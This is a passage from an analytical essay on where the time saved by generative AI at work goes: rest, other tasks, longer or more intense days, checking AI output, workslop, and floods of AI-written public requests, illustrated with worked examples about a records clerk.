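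Suh, Oh and Yoon also suggest that bottlenecks can turn saved time into waiting. If the clerk drafts refund letters faster but the manager still approves them only on Fridays, the office sends no more letters than before. The survey separated actual work from breaks and idle time, so it would probably count the clerk's waiting as on-the-job leisure. But waiting for a signature may not feel very restful, and it gives the manager a reason to give her other work.

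### Can the Danish and Korean results both be right?

The two surveys' results seem to conflict, since few Danes chose breaks, while the Bank of Korea economists describe leisure as the main use of saved time. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Korean respondents estimated output separately for each task. If a clerk saves an hour on letters and spends it on filing, she reports less time on letters and the same number of letters. In a comparison of time saved with output, this looks the same as an hour of rest. The Korean results are therefore compatible with the Danish answer that people moved on to other tasks.

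The Danish results also don't rule out that workers used some of the saved time to rest. The survey asked people directly whether they expected to take more breaks, and some may have been reluctant to admit it, even in a confidential questionnaire. Korean respondents only had to report their hours at work and their hours of actual work, which may have made it easier to reveal idle time. The samples also differed, with the Danish study covering 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024 and the Korean study covering the whole workforce about six months later.

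I think most of the saved time probably went into other work, and a substantial minority into rest. The Korean figures suggest that about a third went into rest, but that is a rough estimate from one survey.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Fortune (2026) reported that in research by Zoom, which sells AI tools for meetings, 70% of workers said AI was helping them step away from their screens. That is ten times the share of Danish users who chose extra breaks. People may well agree when someone suggests that AI helps them take breaks, but think first of the next task when they choose from a list.

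Self-reports can show that people have noticed a change and describe the kinds of task they have taken on, but they are much less reliable for tracking where an hour a week went. A saving of 3% is about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, and few people know how they spent a particular 14 minutes. Humlum and Vestergaard had to estimate the saving from broad bands, counting everyone who reported saving less than 15 minutes a day as saving 7.5 minutes. They also acknowledge that workers may overestimate the benefits of AI, so some of the time reported as moved to other tasks may never have been saved.

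### Larger savings since 2025

More recent surveys, mostly from the United States, suggest that there is now more time to reallocate. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that US workers' estimates of the time they saved rose from 1.6% of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If users work average hours, dividing the time saved by the share of users gives a saving of 5–6% of hours per user in both periods. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from more people using AI, and the typical user may not have much more time to fill.

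Time savings vary widely around the average. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey in which 27% of workers said they used AI for administrative tasks. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 15% said they would have needed more than four extra hours without it, 10% had saved no time, and 3% had needed more time because of AI.

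One survey offers weak evidence that *e* is sometimes greater than 1. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. About one in six of the tasks for which people used AI took more time than before, while at least twice as many took less. AI may have slowed down the tasks that took longer, but Epoch AI points out that people might also be doing more of them or doing them better. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

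*AI at Work* (2026), a survey of regular AI users by the consultancy BCG, gives little support to the World Economic Forum's prediction that saved time will move to strategy and decisions. White-collar staff below management level said they got the least guidance on how to spend the time, and more than half of them did not redirect it to strategic work. A clerk may not be offered strategic work, and without guidance she is likely to spend the saved hour on the next task in her queue.

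## Whether working days become longer or more intense

A clerk who spends the hour AI saves her on the next task in the queue may still finish at five, but her day is more intense because she has fewer pauses. If she also answers a few requests at home in the evening, her day gets longer too. Timesheets may show neither change, so researchers have used time-use diaries to look for longer days, and have looked for more intense ones by observing workers, tracking their computer activity and asking them.

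### American time diaries

The largest estimates of longer hours come from *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the American Time Use Survey, which asks each person once to describe the previous day in 15-minute steps. Its sample covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023 and excludes the technology sector. Because respondents account for the whole day, the survey can capture work done at home that an employer's records would miss.

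The diaries don't show whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated each occupation's exposure to it. They used one of OpenAI's GPT models to compare the occupation's tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents, rate the overlap from 1 to 10, and classify whether each invention would mainly help workers or replace them. They added up five years of ratings at a time and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. For the months around the release of ChatGPT, they used another team's ranking of exposure to generative AI.

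Their main results compare an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three-quarters of the way up.

| Comparison | Extra work per week with higher exposure |
|---|---|
| Change from 2022 to 2023, after ChatGPT appeared | 3.75 hours |
| 2004 to 2023, between occupations | 2.25 hours |
| 2004 to 2023, within the same occupation | 1.15 hours |

The 2.25 hours could partly reflect the kinds of job involved. Management analysts rank near the top for exposure and barbers near the bottom, and analysts might work longer hours than barbers with or without AI. The within-occupation estimate removes such fixed differences by testing whether people in a given occupation worked longer when that occupation ranked higher. About half of the gap, 1.15 hours, remains. But most of those 20 years came before chatbots, and the patents include a 2002 Microsoft patent for auto-completion, so the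 1.15 hours are better evidence about two decades of office software than about ChatGPT.

Leisure fell by about as much as work rose. Over the long period, people in more exposed occupations spent less time relaxing, and less time on sleep, meals and personal care beyond the basic seven hours a day. They spent as long as before on television, games and recreational computing.

### Why 3.75 hours is probably too high

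Few people used generative AI at work in 2023. Even in late 2024, only 28.2% of employed US adults had used it for work in the previous week. If the share of users in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one, and users did all the extra work, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.3). Faster colleagues and competitors may have put pressure on non-users too, but they are unlikely to have added hours on this scale within a year.

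The ChatGPT estimate is based on 8,148 diaries, each covering a single day. The published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the estimate, but the true figure could be far below 3.75 hours. Other changes between 2022 and 2023 may also have affected hours in exposed occupations. Many of these are desk jobs, for example, and employers were still revising their rules on remote work. Jiang and colleagues adjust for trends in each state and industry, but with only one year of data on either side, they can't tell whether hours in these occupations were already rising.

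Workers' ratings also point to a small effect. Jiang and colleagues analysed reviews from 2008 to mid-2023 on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Moving from the lower to the higher exposure level was associated with a drop of 0.025 points in the rating for work-life balance, on a scale from one to five.

### Productivity, monitoring and bargaining power

Even if the estimate is too high, the explanations that Jiang and colleagues test are useful because they suggest who is likely to work longer. They start from a standard economic model of an employer who can't directly see how hard somebody works. In a simple version of it, the worker chooses

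effort = β × γ ÷ k

where β is the share of any extra output that reaches her pay, γ is how much she produces per unit of effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. Jiang and colleagues use hours of work as their measure of effort.

AI that helps people produce more raises γ. An extra hour then earns more, so people who can choose their hours work longer. Jiang and colleagues compare this to the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons's prediction that more efficient engines would increase the use of coal. In the letters example, this corresponds to a value of *e* above 1. The link with hours was stronger when Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how far AI helps workers rather than replaces them, which fits this explanation. With this ranking, the gap in hours between the lower and higher levels was 2.8 when comparing occupations and 1.3 within the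 same occupation. Hourly pay was also about 2.3% higher within the same occupation.

This explanation fits a management analyst better than a clerk. Data entry keyers, bank tellers and office machine operators rank high for exposure to AI but low for help from it, so the model predicts much less extra work for them. A clerk on a fixed salary also has a β close to zero.

Monitoring can change β, because an employer who can measure effort more accurately can tie pay or promotion to it with less risk of rewarding luck. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had the GPT model rate how well AI could monitor each of 65 occupations that people can do from home. After 2020, when remote work spread, the working week grew by 2.2 hours more in occupations at the higher level of exposure to monitoring than in those at the lower level. They found no such link among self-employed people, who have no employer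 to monitor them. This is a good check, but only about a tenth of the respondents are self-employed, and a moderate effect is easy to miss in a small group. The pandemic also changed much else about remote jobs.

Bargaining power affects who benefits from faster work. People who become better off usually take part of the gain as free time, but workers have no such reason to cut their hours if the employer keeps most of the gain or passes it on to customers through lower prices. Hours should therefore rise least where employers compete for staff. Jiang and colleagues found that in occupations with many vacancies relative to the number of workers, the increase in hours linked to helpful AI was 2.9 hours smaller than elsewhere, enough to cancel it. When they instead measured competition by how widely jobs were spread across employers, the difference was only 0.75 hours, so the size of the effect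 is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

Job cuts don't seem to explain the longer hours in these diaries, since exposure had no clear link with employment up to 2023.

### Eight months in a technology company

Diaries can show when people work, but not why they started. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the reasons at an American technology company with about 200 employees, and published their first findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. They observed staff on site two days a week from April to December 2025, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and held more than 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company did not require anyone to use AI, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term,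 study finds*.

In an interview with Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, Ye described three ways in which work became more intense. One was task expansion, in which people took on work that would previously have gone to a colleague or that nobody would have attempted. Product designers, for example, began to write code. Others returned to long-postponed jobs because AI could deal with them in the background. In the records office, a clerk might start on the simple refunds and also decide to re-index ten years of old files. The re-indexing doesn't reduce anyone else's work, so it adds to the office's total.

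Work also spread into breaks and evenings. Starting a task used to take some effort, such as finding a template or writing from a blank page. With an AI tool, people could start by typing a sentence, so they sent prompts at lunch, before meetings, while a file loaded or in the evening when an idea came to them. Each prompt was quick to write, but somebody then had to read the answer and act on it. People lost the small gaps in the day that had given them some leisure at work.

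People also did more things at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, and others left AI running during meetings or supervised several agents in parallel. They felt they had a "partner" to help with their workload, but they switched between tasks more often because the AI kept returning results. Willison (2026), a programmer who recognised the pattern from personal experience, called the productivity boost "exhausting". The finding about multitasking is the part of the study most likely to apply to current tools, since some users of OpenAI's agent Codex already run several agents at once.

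No manager ordered the extra work. Ye describes a cycle in which people produce more because they can do more, and colleagues and managers then come to expect the higher output as normal. One worker quoted in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you just work the same amount or even more."

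Ye was most surprised that people described single moments so differently from their work as a whole. While prompting and experimenting, they described momentum and new abilities. Looking back, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. The same person could therefore give opposite answers in a survey, depending on whether the question is about the tool or the working week.

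The study has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from AI. A growing company, a new product or a demanding customer could also have made the eight months feel busier. Staff at a technology company are unusually free to create work for themselves. A clerk whose tasks arrive through a queue has fewer chances to do so and may not have access to the office's systems at home. The study gives good evidence of how work can intensify, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how many hours it adds.

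### Rules for using AI

Ranganathan and Ye propose that organisations agree on an "AI practice", meaning shared norms for when to use AI and when to stop. One norm is a short pause before an important decision, when somebody must raise a counterargument or explain how the choice serves the organisation's goals. Another is to put work in sequence. A team would save non-urgent updates for set times and keep some hours free of interruptions, rather than react to each AI output as it appears. They also recommend protecting time for conversation between colleagues, so that people don't spend the day alone with their tools.

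The researchers have not tested whether these norms work. Fixed times for updates would probably reduce interruptions, because a finished draft can usually wait an hour. The norms are less suited to pressure from managers. If the manager of the records office doubles a clerk's quota of letters, a protected hour in the morning leaves the clerk with more letters to finish in the afternoon. The clerk would need an agreement about the quota itself.

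### ActivTrak's computer records

ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) summarises computer activity records from 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations between 2023 and 2025. ActivTrak sells the software that collects these records. In its announcement, the company concludes that most companies lack reliable data on how AI changes work, a problem it claims its product solves.

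ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and the 180 days after they began to use AI. Their time on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. No category of activity fell, and the smallest rise was 27%.

AI can't plausibly have caused increases this large in ordinary working days. If every category grew by at least 27%, so did their total. The average working day in ActivTrak's 2025 data was 8 hours and 44 minutes, so it would have had to be at least 1 hour 50 minutes shorter before AI, unless people had spent much of the day on activities that the software didn't count. But the average day across all employees shrank by nine minutes between 2023 and 2025. Some people may have started using AI when they began a new job or moved to a role with more computer work, and either change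 would raise every category at once. ActivTrak gives no matching figures for people who did not adopt AI. In the randomised Microsoft trial, which had a comparison group, time on email fell.

ActivTrak compares users with non-users on focused time, its measure of uninterrupted work. AI users lost 23 minutes of it a day, or 9%, while non-users saw almost no change. This fits the multitasking that Ye described, although people who take up AI may differ from non-users in other ways. It is also compatible with the Microsoft trial, in which regular users gained nearly four hours a week in long stretches without email, because someone can spend an hour without email switching between a chatbot, a spreadsheet and a colleague's messages.

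The rest of ActivTrak's data is mixed. Average productive time on Saturdays rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, presumably among those who worked on Saturdays. But the share of employees whom ActivTrak classes as overutilised fell from 12% to 7%, and only 5% were at risk of burnout. Working days can therefore become denser while fewer people are overworked. These figures cover all employees, so the changes cannot be attributed to AI.

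### What workers reported in 2026

A 2026 survey by Jabra, which sells headsets and video equipment for meetings, covered about 6,000 knowledge workers in six markets. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* that 85% said they were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, and only 35% said that any type had shrunk. Administrative and coordination tasks had grown for 49%, and routine execution for 40%.

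At least half of the respondents must therefore have reported an increase in at least one kind of work and a decrease in none. They may have been working longer or faster, or they may have noticed new duties more readily than ones that had faded away. Jabra attributes the growth to AI, but the question as Tilo reports it was about changes over the past year, whatever their cause. The company also presents the rise in collaboration and meetings as a good thing, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells meeting equipment.

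The second survey, by Owl Labs, asked more directly about AI. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) reports that, in a nationally representative sample of 2,014 full-time employees in the UK, 57% said AI had raised expectations of how much they should complete in a working day, and 68% said it had made them more productive. Owl Labs sells technology for hybrid meetings, but it has less obvious reason to exaggerate this result than Jabra has to praise meetings.

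Higher expectations add to a clerk's workload only if they exceed what the saved time allows. That can easily happen, because a manager may overestimate the saving when staff do. In the same survey, 35% said their work-related stress had risen over the past year, though they did not necessarily blame AI. 59% believed that their employer used monitoring technology, most often to record when they logged in and out, but Jiang and colleagues' explanation requires more sophisticated monitoring than that.

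### Why recorded hours in Denmark did not change

Using Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in chatbot users' hours by the end of 2024 and ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. By contrast, the 3.75 hours in the American diaries is nearly 11% of average working time. Light use is unlikely to explain the Danish result, because it was the same for intensive users and early adopters.

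The results differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. The American study compares occupations by their exposure to AI, not by whether workers use it. If clients start to expect faster reports from every analyst, including those who don't use chatbots, the American study would count the extra hours, while the Danish study would largely miss them because it compares users with non-users. The American method would also pick up the effects of anything else that happened to analysts in 2023.

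Unpaid work may explain another part of the gap, since the diaries count it and the Danish records probably miss it. But to close the gap, unpaid work would have to average around three hours a week at a time when most people did not use AI at all, and prompts at lunch and on some evenings are unlikely to add up to that. Denmark's institutions may also matter, since collective agreements cover most employees there and Jiang and colleagues' own results suggest that hours rise less where workers have more bargaining power.

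The Danish records are better evidence on paid hours because they cover actual users and give much more precise estimates. They suggest that chat assistants had little or no effect on the length of the paid day up to 2024, though the day may have become more intense.

The evidence for more intense days is weaker, since it comes mainly from one company and from firms with products to sell. Most chatbot users in the Danish survey also said their workload had not grown, so chat assistants probably did not usually make work more intense. More intense work seems most likely for people who can choose their own tasks, particularly if they run several agents at once.

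### When passable work becomes cheap

AI might also lead employers to ask for less effort. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) make this argument in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, using a model similar to Jiang and colleagues'. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful and reliable work only a little easier. A clerk can get an acceptable letter from a chatbot in seconds, but she still has to read the file to be sure that the letter is right.

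In the model, careful work always succeeds, while quick work succeeds with probability *q*. The employer sees only the result, so it pays a wage *w* for success and nothing for failure. Careful work costs the clerk an effort worth *C* and quick work an effort worth *c*. She chooses careful work only if it leaves her at least as well off:

w − C ≥ q × w − c, which means w ≥ (C − c) ÷ (1 − q)

AI lowers the worker's cost of both careful work (*C*) and careless work (*c*), but it lowers *c* by more. The gap *C* − *c* widens, so the employer has to pay more to make careful work worthwhile for the worker.

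Suppose a day of correct letters is worth £400 to the records office, quick work succeeds 80% of the time, and the clerk would accept any job that leaves her at least £20 better off after the cost of her effort.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of careful work to the clerk | £50 | £45 |
| Cost of quick work to the clerk | £30 | £15 |
| Wage needed for careful work | £100 | £150 |
| Wage needed for quick work | £50 | £35 |
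| Office's gain from careful work | £300 | £250 |
| Office's gain from quick work | £270 | £285 |

Before AI, the office does best by paying £100 for careful work. Once AI makes every kind of letter easier to write, the office does best by paying a flat £35 and accepting that a fifth of the work will fail. The clerk's gain after effort falls from £50 to £20, and the office's gain falls from £300 to £285.

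An office that foresaw this would not introduce AI. But Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't stop staff from quietly using chatbots, and each clerk has a reason to do so as long as her pay scheme stays the same. They call the first arrangement a "good job" and the second a "bad job", which is narrower, more standardised and lower-paid. The switch from good to bad jobs is most likely where workers have poor alternatives. If the clerk could easily find a better job elsewhere, the office would have to pay her well anyway, and quick work would save it less.

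Jiang and colleagues also expect workers with poor alternatives to be worse off, but because they work longer hours. They assume that AI raises the reward for effort, whereas the other theory assumes that AI lets workers lose less by cutting corners. Both theories could be right about different jobs. An analyst who can sell more reports may work longer, while a clerk who sends standard replies may no longer be rewarded for careful work.

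Fahn and colleagues, who present a theory without data of their own, predict lower pay for workers with poor alternatives and smaller pay differences within a job. The available evidence on pay does not yet support this. Average pay among Danish chatbot users had not changed detectably by late 2024, and in the American data average pay rose slightly with exposure to AI. These averages could hide a fall among clerks with few other job options, and employers may take several years to redesign jobs.

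The model also assumes a fixed amount of work. Its "low effort" means less care over each letter, not necessarily less work in a day. An office that accepts passable letters could ask a clerk for 80 instead of 40, leaving the clerk with a less skilled job and no more time to rest.

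## Checking AI output and answering more incoming text

AI can write a letter in seconds, but reading it can still take several minutes. A clerk who uses AI has to read its drafts before she sends them. She also receives more text than before, because her colleagues and the public can now write faster too.

### When checking uses up the saving

Suppose the clerk needs 15 minutes to write a letter herself. With AI, she gets a draft in 2 minutes and checks it against the file in 5. If she finds a mistake, the repair takes another 10. AI saves her time only if

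drafting time + checking time + (error rate × repair time) < manual time

The error rate is the share of drafts that need a repair. At 30%, the average letter takes 2 + 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 minutes. At 80%, it takes 15 minutes, which eliminates the saving.

| Error rate | Average time per letter | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 5% | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 30% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
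| 80% | 15 minutes | None |
| 100% | 17 minutes | 2 minutes lost |

The clerk has to check every letter but repair only the faulty ones, so checking takes more of her time than repairs once the AI is fairly accurate. At an error rate of 5%, halving the errors would save her 15 seconds a letter, while halving the checking time would save two and a half minutes. A tool that shows which page of the file each fact came from could therefore save her more time than a more accurate one.

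Checking time also varies a lot between tasks. The clerk can confirm the office's opening hours at a glance but may have to redo the calculation to check a complicated refund. If the check took 13 minutes, AI would save no time, even with perfect drafts.

The rule assumes that she catches every mistake. If she misses some, her timesheet looks better than it should because it leaves out the time somebody else will spend dealing with the consequences.

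### Why rare errors can still require a check

If only one draft in a hundred is wrong, the clerk might do better to send them all unread. Let *e* be the error rate and *D* the time it takes to sort out a wrong letter after it has gone out. Checking is worthwhile if

5 + 10e < D × e, which means D > 10 + 5 ÷ e

At an error rate of 5%, the checks are justified only if a wrong letter would cause at least 110 minutes' worth of trouble. At 1%, the threshold is eight and a half hours. A wrong telephone number rarely causes that much trouble, but a letter that wrongly refuses somebody a document she needs in court easily could.

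This calculation counts only time, but somebody also has to answer for the letter. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) use "release work" to mean whatever people do to make an AI draft defensible before it goes to a client. They interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. One sales and marketing lead said that even when the output seemed correct, finding references to defend it still took research. A partner in a legal practice had a librarian check legislation against official sources.

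The tools of 2023 made far more mistakes than current ones, so these workers probably had to correct more output than they would today. But the sales lead was looking for references to support output that already seemed right, and a better model doesn't remove that task. A clerk who signs a refusal must be able to explain the rule behind it if the customer calls. And even if only one of her hundred letters is wrong, she doesn't know which one without checking.

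Some checks need a person who already knows the answer. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes how AI note-takers can lead people to skip meetings, leaving fewer people able to challenge the AI's account. The paper also quotes a worker, new to administrative duties, who strips filler from AI-written reports and sometimes adds a grammatical error to show colleagues that a human was involved. This editing takes time even when the draft is correct, and it doesn't make the report more accurate.

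### How much time checks and repairs take

Software companies have published most of the estimates. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports a Workday survey in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. UC Today's *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* covers a UK survey by Glean, in which workers saved 12 hours a week but spent 6.3 of them giving the AI context, supervising it and correcting its errors. In the letter example, at a 30% error rate, checks and repairs take up 8 of the 13 minutes that the clerk saves on drafting, or about 60%.

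Both companies sell AI products, and 12 hours is about ten times the weekly saving that Danish chatbot users estimated. The percentages are probably more informative than the hours, though they also depend on people's guesses. A third survey, by the automation company Zapier, covered more than 1,100 US users of AI in large organisations. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 58% of them spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 92% said AI made them more productive. A person can spend that long on revisions and still be more productive if AI saves them more time than the revisions take.

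Checking AI output may also be as tiring as writing. In a Gallup survey described in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort.

### Workslop

When senders don't check AI output, readers have to. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab popularised the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers.

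Recipients spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. From this and respondents' pay, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per affected employee. In a company of 10,000 people, 4,000 would be affected, at a total cost of about $9 million a year. Press reports often left out the word "affected", but the average across all employees is about $74 a month.

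Measuring AI's effect on readers requires comparing what they received with what they would have received without it. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that people sent poor work before chatbots existed, and that someone who sends careless AI text might have sent careless text anyway. The survey also asked only about bad AI work, so a reader who spent two hours on a useless report and saved three thanks to a clear one would count as having lost two hours. Collins also notes that about 10% of respondents said workslop made the sender seem more capable or trustworthy, which suggests that some of them answered carelessly.

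BetterUp has a partial answer to the first criticism. Its researcher Alex Liebscher told the journalist Katie Jacobs that an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. If so, AI accounts for about a sixth of the two hours, and the $9 million falls to roughly $1.5 million. That estimate would be too low if AI also makes bad documents more common, which is plausible because they take so little effort to produce. BetterUp has an interest in a high figure because it sells training that it presents as a remedy.

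The same research group later published *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), based on a representative survey of 962 US desk workers. This time 38% had received workslop, and they lost around 3.4 hours a month to it. Spread over all desk workers, that is about 18 minutes a week. By US workers' own estimates, AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in mid-2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Workslop would therefore cancel about a third of that saving if AI caused all the lost time, and much less if most of the work would have been poor without AI. The comparison is rough because desk workers probably save more time than the average worker.

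More than half of respondents (52.7%) admitted sending some workslop. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked for employers that encouraged AI use, or did not feel safe speaking up. A manager who tells everyone to use AI but leaves no time for checks could therefore create more work for others in the office.

The burden seems to come from a minority of colleagues. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) reports from the same research that recipients blamed an average of 2.2 people, or about one in five of those they worked with closely. But recipients can misjudge both the tool and the sender. AI can give a report with little substance the structure and vocabulary of a good one, and de Fine Licht argues that the sender may have worked hard on it but lacked the time or knowledge to do better. People also hide their use of AI.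 *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own.

### What colleagues expect of each other

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft. An open question covered what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work they receive. Of those who answered, 63.6% expected the sender to read and verify the work. About 19% complained that AI moved work to the reader, who had to check claims, read through unnecessary text or redo the task.

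A few respondents objected to notes asking the recipient to "please verify" AI-generated text, because they leave the checking to the recipient. One had written a document, then received a colleague's AI summary of it and was asked to confirm that the summary was right. These answers are about what people think is fair, so they can't show how often such things happen. Still, Microsoft sells AI assistants and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the complaint.

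The extra checks may fall especially on specialists. In the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye observed, engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting colleagues' AI-assisted work, according to the news site TechRound. Some of this happened in formal code reviews, but much of it was informal help in chat threads and quick conversations at people's desks. A designer who writes her own code may not have to wait for an engineer to write it, but an engineer may still spend an afternoon reviewing and correcting it. In the records office, the finance specialist might do fewer refunds but spend more time checking the clerk's.

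### More requests for information

An office has much less control over what the public sends than over what its own staff do. Freedom of information (FOI) laws let people ask public bodies for the records they hold. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees these requests. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says that AI "may explain" why many public authorities received more requests in 2025. Staff told the ICO that AI-written requests can be very long, repetitive and broader, and can make it harder to work out what the person wants. Some also misquote the law, according to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026).

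A public body can't simply ignore such a request. As the law firm Clarke Willmott notes, a request that AI drafted is still valid.

Lincolnshire County Council received 1,992 freedom of information (FOI) requests in the 2025/26 financial year, 18% more than the year before, according to AllMind's *Council says AI behind increase in FOI requests*. That is about six more requests each week. The council answered 83% within 20 working days, just short of its 85% target. If each request also took 10% longer, the total work would have grown by about 30%.

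The council said AI was only part of the reason. Central government shows a similar pattern, with requests to departments and agencies at record highs (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). But a local controversy or a newspaper campaign can also bring in hundreds of requests, and the totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Even a reliable count of AI-written requests wouldn't show how many requests AI had added, since many of the people who sent them would have written anyway.

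A better test would compare written requests with telephone enquiries to the same office, which chatbots affect less. If both grew by 18%, AI would be an unlikely explanation. The extra length is easier to attribute to AI than the extra requests are, because somebody who types one line into a chatbot can get back a page of formal prose.

Some of the additional requests are worth having. A clear request from somebody who would once have given up adds to the clerk's workload, but answering it is part of the office's job. The law firm Slaughter and May, which sees the same trend in people's requests for their own personal data, says AI may help those who used to struggle with formal letters. The Scottish Information Commissioner says in *Using AI to make FOI requests* that AI can make requests clearer and more focused, though it can also add invented facts and needless complexity.

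### Complaints and planning objections

Welsh councils have reported the same trend in complaints. An annual report from Rhondda Cynon Taf says staff noticed more complaints about adult and children's services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Newport City Council described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Ceredigion has changed its complaints policy in response (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*).

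The number of complaints that look AI-written can rise without an increase in total complaints. A family unhappy with a care assessment might have complained anyway, in a shorter letter. Staff may also assume that AI wrote any long, polished letter, much as colleagues do when they label something workslop.

The widest collection of cases comes from Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that they found 84 cases in 11 countries where public bodies or credible observers blamed a surge in communications on the public's use of AI. The cases include information requests, responses to planning consultations and civil court claims. They show that the concern is widespread, but not how large the effect is, because the researchers looked for cases in which somebody had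 already blamed AI. An overloaded office might blame AI for a backlog that staff cuts had caused.

The same mechanism could apply to job applications and benefit appeals, which AI also makes much quicker to write. The effect on workload would differ because an employer can close a vacancy after 200 applications, while an appeals office generally has to consider each case it receives.

### When AI also handles the reply

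Offices can also use AI to sort incoming letters, summarise them and draft answers. Lincolnshire is considering this for its information requests, though staff would still check the replies. Suppose the records office receives 100 requests a week and spends half an hour on each. The table applies Lincolnshire's 18% increase to this example, and the other figures are invented.

| | Requests a week | Time per request | Total time |
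|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| The public uses AI | 118 | 33 minutes | 65 hours |
| The office uses AI too | 118 | 20 minutes | 39 hours |
| Requests reach double the original number | 200 | 20 minutes | 67 hours |

In this example, the office spends less time on requests than before as long as it receives fewer than 150 a week. An 18% increase is well within that limit, so if AI can cut the time per request by a third, the saving could more than offset the growth seen in Lincolnshire. The saving would be smaller if staff spend most of their time finding records and deciding what the office may release, and the AI only drafts the covering letter. An agent that also searched the files could save much more.

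But a member of the public can send an AI-written request without reading it, while the office is responsible for its reply. If AI did everything except a five-minute check of each reply, 600 requests would still take the original 50 hours. Few offices would receive that many requests while each one depends on a person who wants to know something, but that limit weakens if agents start sending requests on people's behalf, with little effort or attention from them.

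Faster replies may also lead to further correspondence. The ICO notes that people who use AI to read and respond to a reply can send back long, complex emails that take staff time to handle. If the office answers with another long AI draft, the exchange may grow without either person learning much. One worker in the Microsoft survey feared a similar exchange between colleagues, with one person's AI writing to another's.

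Schmitz, Hammond and Chan expect governments to respond with fees and other barriers rather than more capacity. A small fee would protect the clerk's time by discouraging requests that nobody cares much about. It would also deter some of the people AI has helped to write to the office for the first time.

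## Clinical notes and patient messages

The time AI saves is unusually easy to track in health care, because the system in which doctors write their notes also logs how long they spend in it. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on doctors' memories. Writing up a visit is administrative work, but because an expensive specialist does it, her employer has a strong reason to fill any time she saves with more patients.

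Many doctors once dictated their notes and left the typing, filing and billing codes to other staff. Electronic records moved much of this work to doctors, who must also answer messages that patients send through online portals. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* describes an overwhelming surge in these messages, many of them administrative or routine.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI note-taking, analysed logs from five US academic health systems. Before adopting AI, the clinicians who later used it (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) spent 7.4 hours in the record for every 8 hours of scheduled patient time. About 2.7 of those hours went on documentation, and 3.5 fell outside scheduled hours.

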